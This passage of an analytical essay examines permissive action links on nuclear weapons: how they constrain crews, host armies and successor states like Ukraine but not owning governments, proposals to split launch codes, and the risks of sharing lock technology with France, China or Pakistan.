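| Force | Main threat behind the arrangement | Communications | Trust in officers | Cost of a lost code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American submarines before about 1997 | An attack that cut them off | Uncertain, but a launch needed an order anyway | High, if several acted together | One submarine's missiles, with many other weapons left |
| American submarines since then | Unauthorized use, as well as attack | The order brings the code | Lower | The same |
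| British Trident submarines | An attack that kills the government | Reliable in tests, but perhaps with nobody left to send an order | Very high | Possibly the whole deterrent |
| Soviet and Russian forces | Surprise attack and disobedience | Perimetr as a backup | Low, so organizations check one another | Depends on whether Perimetr can send codes |

A lost code would do more harm to Britain than to the United States, which explains much of the difference between their submarines. Britain keeps one submarine on patrol at a time and has no other nuclear weapons. If that crew could not get its code, Britain might be unable to retaliate at all. The United States has several submarines at sea as well as bombers and land-based missiles, so it can accept a small chance that one crew will be locked out.

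Arceneaux classifies command systems by when they give the people holding the weapons the ability to use them. British crews have that ability from the day they sail, and American crews get it with the launch order. Russian units would probably get it early in a crisis, when mistakes and false alarms are most likely. Coded locks can delay that moment, as can storing warheads separately or giving them to another organization, but a code is one of the few methods that work for submarines on patrol.

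### What a clean record proves

No crew is publicly known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authority, with or without a coded lock. Williscroft (1993), in *Deliberate Nuclear War*, defended the American system of screening and supervising personnel partly because it had worked for more than thirty years. Britain, which has kept a missile submarine at sea continuously since 1969, could make the same argument today.

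But a rare event may not happen for a long time even if the risk is unacceptable. If unauthorized launches occur at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

e^(−rT)

Suppose that British procedures would allow an average of one unauthorized launch a century. The chance of no such launch in the 57 years from 1969 to 2026 would still be about 57 percent. It would fall to 5 percent only if the average rate were one launch every 19 years. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but it is little help in telling whether the annual risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

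Most of those years were also peaceful. The procedures have never been tested in the conditions that worried planners most, such as when a crew has lost contact with home and believes that a war has begun.

A clean record also doesn't prove that procedures worked. If Blair is right about the sleeping Minuteman crews, neither the two-person rule nor the lock was working properly before 1977, but the record stayed clean because nobody launched anything.

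The absence of unauthorized explosions doesn't show that locks prevented them either, because no well-documented case shows a PAL stopping someone who was trying to set off a weapon. Deliberate tests are more informative. Sandia learned more about its first coded switch from John Kane's successful attack than it could have learned from years in which nobody tried to defeat it. A navy could similarly test its procedures with drills to see whether a crew would accept a forged order or follow a captain who had no order.

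## Why the locks bind subordinates but not the owning state

A submarine crew, a pilot on alert and a soldier guarding a storage vault hold weapons on a government's behalf. A PAL lets them keep a weapon they cannot use. It works because they lack the unlock code, detailed knowledge of the weapon's design, the tools to take it apart and rebuild it, and enough time to finish before someone stops them. The state that owns the weapon has all of these. Its agencies generate the codes, its technicians open the weapons for maintenance, and its laboratories could build a version without the lock.

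### Code, knowledge, tools and time

The code is the most valuable of the four resources because anyone who has it can open the lock without understanding how it works. Someone without the code needs knowledge, tools and time to get around the lock. Better knowledge and tools make the work faster, and an attacker with plenty of time can acquire both, so time is the clearest difference between a criminal and a government.

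The entries in this table are judgments based on the public record, since the strength of modern PALs is classified.

| Actor | Unlock code | Design knowledge | Tools | Time | What the lock does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch crew | Only after an order | How to operate the weapon | Field equipment | Minutes or hours | Prevents use without an order |
| Local commander | Only if headquarters releases it | Some, through technicians | Field workshops | Hours or days | Prevents use until the code arrives, and nothing afterward |
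| Thief | No | Usually little | Whatever a small group can carry or buy | Until recovery forces arrive | Delays use, and may disable the weapon |
| Host army | No | Some, from operating the aircraft or missiles | National workshops and laboratories | Days, or much longer if its government supports it | Delays use while the owning state responds |
| Successor state | No | Possibly a lot, if it inherits designers | Factories and laboratories | Months or years, unless others intervene | Adds delay and cost |
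| Owning state | Yes | Complete | Complete | As much as it needs | Almost nothing, unless a code fails to arrive |

A weapon can also pass from one of these actors to another. Blair (1992) described a fear after the Soviet breakup that renegades would steal or buy a weapon while thousands of small warheads were in transit, then offer it on the black market. If a government with its own laboratories bought the weapon, it might be able to defeat a lock that the renegades could not.

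A simple model shows how much the lock's value depends on time. Suppose that getting around a lock takes n days, and that each day the owner has a probability p of recovering the weapon. If the days are independent, the chance that the attacker finishes is:

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a lock takes a week to break (all figures here are invented). If a small gang has the weapon, and police and soldiers have a 50 percent chance of finding the gang each day, the gang has less than a 1 percent chance of breaking the lock in time. If an army holds the weapon on its own territory, and the owner has only a 1 percent chance of recovering it each day, the army's chance is about 93 percent. The same lock therefore protects the weapon against the gang but not against the army.

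### Greece and Turkey in 1974

A host army was the hardest threat the designers of the first locks had in mind, and Wiesner admitted in his memorandum for the White House that the locks could not fully guard against it.

In July 1974 Greek officers overthrew the president of Cyprus with the support of Greece's military government, and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members with American nuclear weapons at their bases. Some of the weapons in at least one of the two countries still had no PALs. The United States reportedly moved the bombs from both countries' alert aircraft into storage.

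This response restored the separation between weapon and aircraft that the alert forces had given up. It would have made sense even if every weapon had been locked, because a PAL does not stop anyone from taking a weapon, damaging it or using it as leverage. In such a crisis, the lock mainly gives the owner time to move its weapons.

American planning for allied bases assumed that the host government controlled its forces, but Bellovin mentions an apparent standoff between one country's army and air force. In a coup or civil conflict, the custodians may not know which local officers will protect them. A lock helps here because it stays closed whichever faction controls the base, as long as the code is kept elsewhere.

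### Incirlik after the 2016 coup attempt

On July 15, 2016, part of Turkey's military tried to overthrow the government. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, refueled the plotters' fighters. The authorities closed the airspace around the base, cut its outside electricity for about a week, and arrested its Turkish commander. Outside analysts estimated that the United States kept about fifty B61 nuclear bombs there, in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters.

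Nobody is publicly known to have tried to take the bombs, and the debate that followed was about what would have happened if someone had. Defenders of the deployment could point to the vaults, the American guards and the PALs. Critics replied that these protections depended on the emergency being brief and the host country being friendly. Days after the coup attempt, the journalist Eric Schlosser wrote that someone with the right tools and training could open a vault and bypass a bomb's PAL in a few hours.

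Schlosser's estimate is much lower than the claims of the 1980s that even a national laboratory could not bypass the newest locks. No public test has settled the matter. The two sides disagree less about policy than about how many hours or days a lock would hold. On either view, the PAL gives guards or reinforcements time to recover the weapon.

Whether that time would have been enough depends on who seized the base. A few mutinous officers inside the base would have faced the American troops already there. If the Turkish government had taken it, the United States might have had to fight an ally, negotiate, or destroy the bombs in place. American commanders would also have needed to reach a base whose airspace and electricity the Turkish government controlled. In 2016 the government quickly cut off both, even though it was on the American side.

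### The warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had more nuclear weapons on its territory than any country except Russia and the United States. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 tactical (shorter-range) weapons.

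Ukraine gradually gained physical control of much of this arsenal. In April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk claimed "administrative" control over the strategic forces, meaning control of their operations apart from command and control. By the middle of that year, bomber units at two bases had taken an oath to Ukraine. The personnel guarding the four central warhead stores had done the same by mid-1993, though the top missile commanders kept their Soviet oath until early 1994.

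Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, says in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) that Ukrainian officials told the Americans in late 1993 that only Ukrainian personnel ran the warhead stores. Retired Russian officers later confirmed this to him and said they had trusted the Ukrainians because they had served with them.

Moscow kept the ability to launch. Budjeryn writes that launch authority rested with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and with Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics. The missile force was a single system with buried cables that led directly to Moscow. NTI's *Ukraine* states that Ukraine never had operational control of the weapons.

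Kravchuk wanted at least a veto, so he asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button" that could stop a launch from Ukrainian soil, in effect his own lock against the owning state. Yakov Aizenberg, whose company in Kharkiv designed guidance and targeting systems for the missiles, told a government meeting in April 1992 that nobody could add one without Russia's consent. Budjeryn later concluded, in a book that Pifer summarizes, that Kravchuk's veto depended on whether the general commanding the missiles in Ukraine would consult him after receiving an order from Moscow. Ukrainian officials, however, told American diplomats that a launch also required an order from Kravchuk. Pifer does not resolve the disagreement. On both accounts, Ukraine might have been able to prevent a launch but could not order one alone.

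Moscow had less control over the bombers' weapons. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, wrote that Ukraine might have de facto custody of about 670 bomber warheads. He understood that their locks still used Russian codes, and that Russia had removed guidance parts from the cruise missiles. Removing the parts would have hindered Ukraine's use of the missiles even if it had bypassed the locks.

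### How long Ukraine would have needed

Published estimates range from several months to seven years, largely because they describe different tasks.

Blair gave the shortest estimate in the summer of 1993. He thought that if Ukraine seized the missile forces intact, it might get around the Russian locks rapidly. The main remaining obstacle to deterring Moscow would then be programming new targets. All of this might take "several months" if Russia did not interfere.

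Senior Russian officers told TIME that breaking the codes would take six months to a year. They said Ukraine was making an all-out effort, mainly so that it could use its cruise missiles and bombs, which could reach targets in Russia. The officers presumably knew the locks well, but they had a reason to make the danger sound close, because Russia was trying to persuade the West to press Ukraine to disarm.

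Budjeryn herself estimates that full operational control, which involves more than opening the locks, would have taken 12 to 18 months. The longest estimate, five to seven years, is for restoring Ukraine's nuclear potential. The Kyiv Independent reports this 1990s estimate without saying who produced it.

By these figures, the lock seems to have been one of the smaller obstacles, since a state that opened it in six months would still have needed years to build the industry to sustain an arsenal. However, nobody has shown publicly that Ukraine tried to open the locks, so the estimates are predictions. They also assume that Ukraine could have worked undisturbed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, when Ukraine announced that it intended to gain operational control, Russian military officials said that interfering with the command system would be a direct military threat to Russia.

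### Why Ukraine gave the warheads up

In July 1990, while Ukraine was still part of the Soviet Union, its parliament declared that it would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. Budjeryn connects the declaration to the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and to the wish for independence. Keeping Soviet nuclear weapons would have tied the country to Moscow. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped to draft the declaration, explained that Ukraine could not have a nuclear force separate from Russia's, "given the technology and control systems".

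The locks are part of Vasylenko's reason, along with the cables, command posts and maintenance that also led back to Russia. But when Kravchuk gathered defense officials and nuclear scientists in April 1992 to discuss nuclear policy, they talked mostly about how to disarm safely and on terms that suited Ukraine, and only briefly about command and control. In December the foreign ministry told Western embassies that Ukraine had chosen not to seek control of the explosive devices because it did not intend to possess them.

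Maintenance was harder to solve. Ukrainian factories had built many of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, so Ukraine had much of the knowledge and many of the tools it needed to maintain the rockets, but not those it needed for the warheads. The head of its missile design bureau suggested that Ukraine maintain Russia's missiles in exchange for Russia maintaining Ukraine's warheads. Even General Volodymyr Tolubko, one of the few open advocates of a Ukrainian deterrent, thought it would require close cooperation with Russia. According to TIME, Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers perform routine maintenance on the missiles, and the Russians worried that the missiles were deteriorating.

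Cost was another reason not to keep the weapons. Pifer and colleagues point out that Ukraine would have had to invest heavily, for example in facilities to produce nuclear material, just as its economy entered a long, severe contraction. Ukraine's foreign ministry warned that keeping the weapons would also bring isolation and sanctions.

Ukraine negotiated terms for giving up the weapons. In January 1994, Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors as compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States agreed to help pay for eliminating the missiles, silos and bombers. That December, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances in Budapest. Russia later violated those assurances by invading. The last strategic warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

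Belarus and Kazakhstan, the other successor states with missiles that Moscow controlled, offer a rough comparison. Belarus gave up its missiles without pressure, Kazakhstan after a short hesitation, and Ukraine only after years of bargaining. The locks cannot explain these differences, because Moscow held the codes in all three cases. They may help explain why all three eventually disarmed, but so may the American and Russian policy of allowing no new nuclear states.

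The locks mattered most at the beginning. Because Moscow held the codes, Ukraine would have had to make a visible and possibly dangerous effort to become a nuclear power. Without the locks, it would have become one by default as soon as a Ukrainian officer took a new oath, and its leaders would have had to decide whether to give up that status.

### Why a PAL does not restrain a president

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. The National Security Council put this policy of sole authority in writing in 1948, fourteen years before Kennedy ordered the first PALs. Kennedy saw no logical reason for the policy. Knight-Boyle quotes what he told the Danish foreign minister about the presidency in 1962: "History had given him this power."

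The Pentagon's war room and its alternate command centers hold the unlock codes, as Blair (2018) explains in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The officers' job there is to send the codes once the president has proved his identity, and the codes unlock the weapons whether or not the order is wise or lawful. The locks can therefore stop a president only if those officers disobey and withhold the codes, which they could in principle do.

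Former officials disagree about how strong that protection is. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of American strategic forces, told Knight-Boyle it was implausible that senior officers would carry out an illegal order without objecting. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, was not very worried about a president who suddenly went mad on an ordinary day. He saw much less protection against one who was erratic during a war, when it is easier to argue that a nuclear strike is legal.

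Blair was skeptical of relying on refusal. The Pentagon normally sends a launch order straight to the firing crews, so other senior commanders would learn of it too late to stop it. The crews know almost nothing about why an order was given. And officers who would refuse an illegal order might still carry out a legal but disastrous one. During the Watergate scandal, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before acting on any strange orders from President Nixon. Blair thought this may have been prudent but was an unreliable stopgap and a bad precedent.

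Russia has a different weakness. According to a working paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, the General Staff's direct access to the unlock and authorization codes would let it start a missile attack without the politicians' permission. Polina Sinovets notes in the forum by Pifer and colleagues that for three days during the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, it was unclear who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Either side could have opened a lock with the right code.

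### Splitting codes between branches of government

Several American proposals would require someone besides the president to approve a first strike. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require authorization from Congress. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced that May would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that the president's order was valid and legal. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the secretary of defense confirm that the order is authentic and the attorney general confirm that it is legal.

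These are rules for people to follow, and a president might ignore them. Splitting the unlock codes would build a similar rule into the hardware. For example, the president's command centers could hold one part of a code and congressional leaders the other, so that neither would work alone.

These proposals restrict the president from striking first but not from retaliating, and a lock cannot detect which of the two a launch is. If the president needs a code from Congress in both cases, an attack on Washington could prevent retaliation. An emergency copy of the whole code would ensure that the president could retaliate, but the president could also use it to strike first.

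Adding more people would reduce the risk of losing the code but weaken the check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the president and one congressional leader each have a 90 percent chance of being reachable in time. If these chances are independent, both will be reachable 81 percent of the time. Giving four leaders identical copies of the second part, any one of which is enough, raises this to almost 90 percent. But if each leader has a 20 percent chance of going along with a reckless order, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one of the four would. Requiring several of them to agree would improve the check but again make the code harder to assemble.

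Knight-Boyle raises similar objections to two-person control in general. A second official might die, be out of reach or disagree with the president, leaving the country unable to respond to an attack. If that official is the secretary of defense, the president has chosen the person meant to provide the check. Giving an unelected official a veto also raises constitutional and democratic problems.

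Even a well-designed split would bind the president only while the codes stayed the same. The National Security Agency and the military both belong to the executive branch, so a president could order them to issue and install new codes without involving Congress. Because changing the codes takes time, the split could stop a sudden order, but probably not a president who had planned ahead or was already fighting a long war.

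To make the restriction last, Congress would need its own control over generating the codes, the equipment that installs them, and weapons maintenance. It would also have to prevent the executive from building weapons without the lock. Most of the restraint would then come from the laws and inspectors that kept the executive from changing the hardware. Knight-Boyle doubts that Congress would pass even the simpler reforms, and expects that no president would limit his own authority. If one administration adopted new procedures, the next could easily reverse them.

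### When delay changes a state's decision

The strongest objection is that a lock can influence a government even if it can be broken, because governments respond to difficulty and deadlines. If gaining independent control takes a year instead of a day, other countries have a year to threaten, pay or persuade the government, and its own officials have a year to change their minds. Even in the owning state, people and agencies may disagree, and the time spent changing codes would give some of them a chance to object.

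Ukraine provides some evidence for this view. Sinovets doubts that the tactical weapons there had PALs, and thinks that Russian officers' uncertainty about the locks explains why they were so anxious to get these weapons out. General Yevgeny Maslin, who headed the Russian directorate responsible for nuclear weapons from 1992, said that Russia's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. When Ukraine suspended the transfers in early 1992, Russian officials threatened that weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations". The tactical weapons were gone by May 1992. Moscow had firmer control over the strategic warheads, which stayed for another four years while the governments bargained.

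The difference in timing fits the idea that secure control gave diplomats more time, but it has other explanations. Tactical weapons were smaller and easier to move, and Budjeryn cites a former Soviet commander who said the military had begun quietly withdrawing them from other regions in the late 1980s. Strategic weapons came under a treaty that took years to ratify. Moscow also had help inside Ukraine's armed forces, where RFE/RL reports that some hierarchies still answered to it.

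The Americans did not treat Moscow's control as a permanent solution either. In 1992, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, proposed keeping Russian-controlled missiles on his territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have allowed this, and the United States had a similar arrangement for its own weapons in Europe. But the Bush administration wanted the weapons removed while it still had the chance.

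Delay influenced Ukraine because it gave other governments time to apply pressure. Russia could threaten force, the United States could offer money, and both could cut off things that Ukraine needed. A buyer of AI chips might be in a similar position if it depended on the seller for repairs or replacements. A state that wants to use its own weapons normally faces no such pressure. Its codes arrive with the order, so the lock delays it by minutes, and foreign governments may not learn of the decision until the missiles are in flight.

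## Whether to share the technology with other states

A government that locks its own weapons also makes other countries safer, since an unauthorized launch could hit any of them. Harold Agnew, who proposed the first coded switch, later said that preventing unauthorized use of any country's weapons mattered most, and he named India, Pakistan, China and Iran. The United States reportedly considered helping the Soviet Union, France, China and Pakistan with their controls, but as far as outsiders can tell, it never gave any of them a working PAL.

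"Sharing" a PAL could mean explaining its principles, handing over its design or supplying a finished device. These carry different risks.

| What changes hands | Example | Main risk to the supplier | Main risk to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Keep the code away from the weapon, and limit the number of tries | Small, since many of the principles are public | Its own engineers may build a weak lock |
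| Designs | Drawings of the lock and of how it fits into a warhead | Revealing how its weapons work and where its locks might fail | It may have to reveal its own warhead design to get useful advice |
| Sealed devices | A finished switch that the recipient cannot open | The recipient may open it anyway and copy it | The device may contain a hidden off switch |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes a study by Ding (2024), who compared American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An engineer can explain a combination lock over an arming socket in a few sentences, but it is much harder to explain a switch buried inside a warhead without discussing the warhead itself.

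### The treaty and the Atomic Energy Act

In Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, the recognized nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such weapons. The treaty recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it set off a nuclear explosion before January 1, 1967. The Soviet Union, France and China meet this condition, but Pakistan, which first tested in 1998, does not.

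The second promise therefore restricts help to Pakistan but not to the other three. Lawyers could argue about whether it rules out helping with a lock, since a lock is meant to prevent a nuclear explosion and doesn't make one possible. But to install a good lock, American engineers might have to help redesign the warhead around it, which comes much closer to helping Pakistan manufacture a weapon.

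The US Atomic Energy Act is a barrier in all four cases. It protects Restricted Data, which includes information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger explained the rules to the French defense minister, Robert Galley, in September 1973, according to a record of their meeting attached to *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1973). Before the United States can give an ally Restricted Data, the president must determine that the risk is not unreasonable, and the ally must be making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security". The Soviet Union and China could not have met the second condition.

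Britain is the main exception. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reports that Richard Ullman, a Princeton professor who revealed the French program in 1989, wrote that the United States and Britain routinely exchanged weapon designs. Although Britain had better access to American designs than any other ally, it left PALs off its Trident missiles because of its policy of last resort.

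### The reported offer to Moscow

Bellovin writes that the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971 and that the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". In another common version, the Soviet Union went on to develop a similar system. Bellovin cites no source for the offer, and the other version is usually told without one too.

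The two accounts are compatible, since Moscow could have turned down American help in 1971 and built its own locks later. The refusal is plausible because the Soviets preferred to have organizations check one another. If General Maslin was right that Russia's forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993, fitting every weapon with a lock took a long time.

It is also unclear what the United States would have offered. In November 1971 it proposed an exchange on nuclear safety to France. *Military Relations with France* (Rogers 1971) contains the text of the proposal, which excluded all Restricted Data, as well as Formerly Restricted Data, a related category that mostly concerns the military use of weapons. Washington is unlikely to have offered its main adversary designs that it was withholding from an ally. If it did make an offer to Moscow, it probably proposed to explain the principles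 or to hold talks.

A natural occasion to offer the technology came in September 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its own arrangements against accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each could decide for itself what improvements it needed, so the agreement did not require either to share a lock.

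RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) refers to American "cooperation with the Soviet Union during the Cold War" on PALs and treats it as a model for dealing with China. Bellovin's account, however, describes only an American offer, which the Soviets declined. If American officials explained the idea of a coded lock to their Soviet counterparts, that could be called cooperation, but it was not a joint project.

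The better-documented cooperation was with Russia after the Cold War. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian nuclear laboratories ran a Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, whose work included storing and monitoring nuclear material. *No PALs For Paks* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007) quotes a New York Times passage that mentions past American aid to Russia on "delicate points of nuclear security". That could easily refer to the laboratory program, and it does not show that the United States shared PALs. RAND also argues that earlier contact between experts makes later cooperation easier, and the laboratory exchanges are better evidence for this than the Soviet story.

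### France and "negative guidance"

According to a popular account, American scientists used "negative guidance" to help France develop PALs. The French described their work, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track, which supposedly kept the Americans within the law. Declassified documents show that negative guidance was real, but they link it to warhead design, and talks on nuclear safety were a separate program.

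The safety program came first. In March 1971, *Military Cooperation with France* (Kissinger 1971) presented President Nixon with three areas of possible aid: advanced computers, ballistic missiles and nuclear safety. Kissinger recommended only limited help with the first two. That November, John Foster, a former Livermore director then in charge of research at the Pentagon, made the proposal on safety in a letter. It discussed specific procedures and systems, which might have included use control.

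By May 1972 the limits were slightly looser. Handyside (1972), in *Status Report on Proposed Nuclear Safety Talks with the French*, reported telling a British diplomat that the talks would not include any Restricted Data that the French did not already have. The Americans could therefore discuss secrets that France had discovered for itself. (The French did not know that the Americans were keeping the British informed.)

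Schlesinger and Galley discussed negative guidance when they met in 1973. France had three possible approaches to a warhead's primary, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon, and wanted help choosing among them. Galley said his government would show the Americans all its atomic data in return for "negative advice". Schlesinger thought the United States could probably give it without breaking the law, but called it "a delicate matter". According to Scowcroft, this advice was France's most urgent need and the help that would save it the most time and money.

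The legal theory was that the Americans would be commenting on French designs rather than revealing their own, but comments can also reveal a great deal. History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) compares the method to a game of twenty questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty answers can identify one design among about a million (2^20). Negative guidance on a lock could reveal just as much, and the Americans would learn from the questions what the French were considering.

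The program had limits. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* told President Ford in 1975 that helping to design French warheads would require a formal agreement and the approval of Congress, and recommended not pursuing it at that time. *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, the directive Kissinger then issued, expanded the safety talks to include underground testing. It allowed the Americans to share information classified as high as Secret, but no Restricted Data.

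In *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, published by WMD Junction, the French nuclear specialist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the declassified files. He writes that the United States is not publicly known to have given France a warhead design, or anything else that France could not have developed alone. He thinks the cooperation may have violated the spirit of American law, and at times perhaps the letter. Ullman wrote in 1989 that it "almost certainly has violated U.S. law", which the White House denied.

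A 1985 agreement provided a firmer legal basis for sharing. According to the Los Angeles Times, it allowed the United States and France to exchange certain classified information about the "safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities and installations". If American advice influenced the coded controls France is known to have, it may well have come through this agreement or the earlier safety talks. There is strong evidence that the United States helped France with nuclear safety, but only weak evidence that it helped with PALs.

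### China's request

Bellovin also reports that China asked for PAL technology in the 1990s. By most accounts, the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about American weapon design. The exact request is not public. The administration's reason was strong if China asked for drawings or a device, but much weaker if China asked only for general principles.

China had been learning from American nuclear specialists for years. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the country as eager to learn after coming late to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. Hecker, a former Los Alamos director, took part in some of this cooperation.

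American and Chinese weapons laboratories held exchanges from 1994 to 1999 on subjects including nuclear storage and ways to verify disarmament. The exchanges stopped the same year a congressional committee publicly accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In the same decade that the United States refused to share its locks, the two countries were able to work together on protecting nuclear material, which does not require either side to explain what is inside a warhead.

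China may also have needed PALs less than the United States did. If it already kept its warheads apart from its missiles in the 1990s, as it did in 2019, a missile crew had no warhead to misuse in peacetime. A lock would have been more useful if China had planned to keep warheads on its missiles.

### Pakistan after 2001

The Pakistani case became public in November 2007, when the New York Times published Sanger and Broad's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007). They reported that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million over six years to help General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president, secure his country's nuclear weapons. The program was highly classified, and the government hid the money in secret parts of the federal budget.

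After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the U.S. administration debated whether to share PALs with Pakistan and decided that the law did not allow it. The reports do not describe a Pakistani request for the devices. According to ENN's *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*, some officials also worried that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons.

The United States instead provided Pakistan with equipment such as helicopters, night-vision devices and nuclear detectors, and trained its personnel. This kind of help mostly strengthens custody. It was useful against thieves but did not replace a PAL as protection against a disloyal custodian.

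The United States could not inspect the Pakistani weapons it was paying to protect, and American officials had trouble judging how well the program worked. Sanger and Broad report a growing debate over whether Washington had done enough and whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal critical details about its arsenal had made the help less effective.

The evidence comes largely from current and former American officials. The day after the story appeared, Pakistan's Foreign Office called it "distorted and exaggerated" and said that Pakistan had always been clear about its "red lines", according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). But the Foreign Office also described Pakistan's efforts to learn from other countries' practices in nuclear safety and export controls. The two governments therefore seem to have agreed that they cooperated but disagreed about how far the cooperation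 went.

Pakistan reportedly developed its own version of a PAL, and Lewis and Tertrais list Pakistan among the countries with coded controls. If so, Pakistan has locks despite the American refusal to share the technology. They may be weaker than the ones the United States could have provided, but outsiders can't compare the two.

### Would a shared lock reduce the danger?

The best argument for sharing is that a supplier benefits even if it distrusts the recipient. If a rogue officer in a rival country launched a missile, it would be as deadly as one launched on the president's orders, and the victims' government might retaliate before learning that the launch was unauthorized. A lock reduces this danger without making the rival's ordered attacks any more destructive.

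Critics worry that sharing the technology rewards proliferation. Pakistan built its weapons outside the NPT, and American help might lead other governments to expect the same if they did so too. This effect is probably small, since few governments would build nuclear weapons just to get help securing them. It would be larger if the help also implied that the United States accepted the new arsenal.

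The Nixon administration faced a similar problem with France. It could not stop the French nuclear program, so it decided to gain some influence over it and learn more about it. Tertrais warns against applying this example too widely. He sees no reasonable comparison with India, because France was an American ally and a legitimate nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India is neither. The treaty objection also applies to Pakistan.

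A more serious objection is that locks may encourage a country to spread its weapons around and keep more of them on alert. Suppose that a lock removes a fraction f of the risk of unauthorized use for each weapon, and that the country then increases the number of ready weapons from N₁ to N₂. If the risk for each weapon is otherwise the same, the total risk changes by a factor of:

(N₂/N₁) × (1 − f)

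If the lock removes 90 percent of the risk and the country doubles its ready weapons, the total falls to 20 percent of what it was. If the country has ten times as many ready weapons, the lock's benefit disappears. (The 90 percent is an invented figure.)

The United States linked locks to dispersal in 1962, when Kennedy approved tripling the number of warheads for allied forces in Europe. If the total risk is the number of weapons multiplied by the risk from each, the locks had to remove at least two-thirds of the risk from each weapon to keep the total from increasing. They also did little about fires and crashes, which become more likely as more weapons leave storage.

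Locks do not necessarily lead to dispersal, since Kennedy might have sent many of the warheads without them. But a supplier should ask how the recipient stores its weapons now and what it would do if it had more confidence in them. A lock is likely to reduce the danger from a bomb that is already on alert, but it could increase the danger if it leads a government to move warheads from central storage onto missiles.

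Sharing a design could also weaken the supplier's own locks. Foreign engineers might find a flaw in the design, and a spy among them could sell the discovery. The buyer might then be able to exploit the same flaw in American weapons with similar locks. Explaining a principle, such as keeping the code out of the weapon, is much less risky, because a good lock should remain secure even if everyone knows the principle.

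To get design advice, the recipient must also share information about its weapons. Galley offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data, but Pakistan would not reveal critical details about its weapons. Even if Congress had removed the legal barriers, American engineers could not have given Pakistan detailed advice on where to put a lock in a warhead they were not allowed to see.

### The fear of a hidden off switch

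If the United States supplied a sealed device, neither side would have to explain its designs. But according to Dawn, the Pakistanis suspected that any American technology in their warheads could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off the weapons.

Pakistan's suspicion that a supplier could hide a disabling code in a PAL was reasonable. PALs are designed to keep a weapon from working, and some American ones also accept a code that disables the weapon. A supplier could add another such code in secret with few changes. Lord Kennet had raised a similar worry about Britain's Trident missiles, and Pakistan had much more reason to worry than a close ally like Britain did.

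A hidden code would still have to reach the lock, and a weapon in a vault with no connection to the outside might never receive it. However, the code could enter through the equipment that custodians use to unlock or test the weapon, particularly if the country that supplied the lock also supplied that equipment. A hidden timer would not need an outside signal.

Testing could not rule out a hidden off switch, so a lock could pass every test and its supplier could still make it fail at a chosen time. Suppose the switch responds to a single secret twelve-digit number. An engineer who tried a million numbers at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

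The recipient could learn more by opening the device and examining its circuits, but a PAL is supposed to resist being opened, and a supplier would not want a foreign government to study it. The seal that protects the supplier's secrets also prevents the recipient from checking for an off switch. The recipient could take apart several samples and install others from the same batch, but only if the supplier agreed to reveal the design and the recipient could verify that all the devices were identical.

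A state offered a lock by a foreign supplier must weigh the risk that a rogue officer might use an unlocked weapon against the risk that the supplier might be able to block a locked weapon's use in a war. A state that built its arsenal to deter powerful enemies will often worry more about the second risk, even if the supplier has no intention of interfering, because the supplier cannot easily prove that the lock has no hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

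### An open-source PAL

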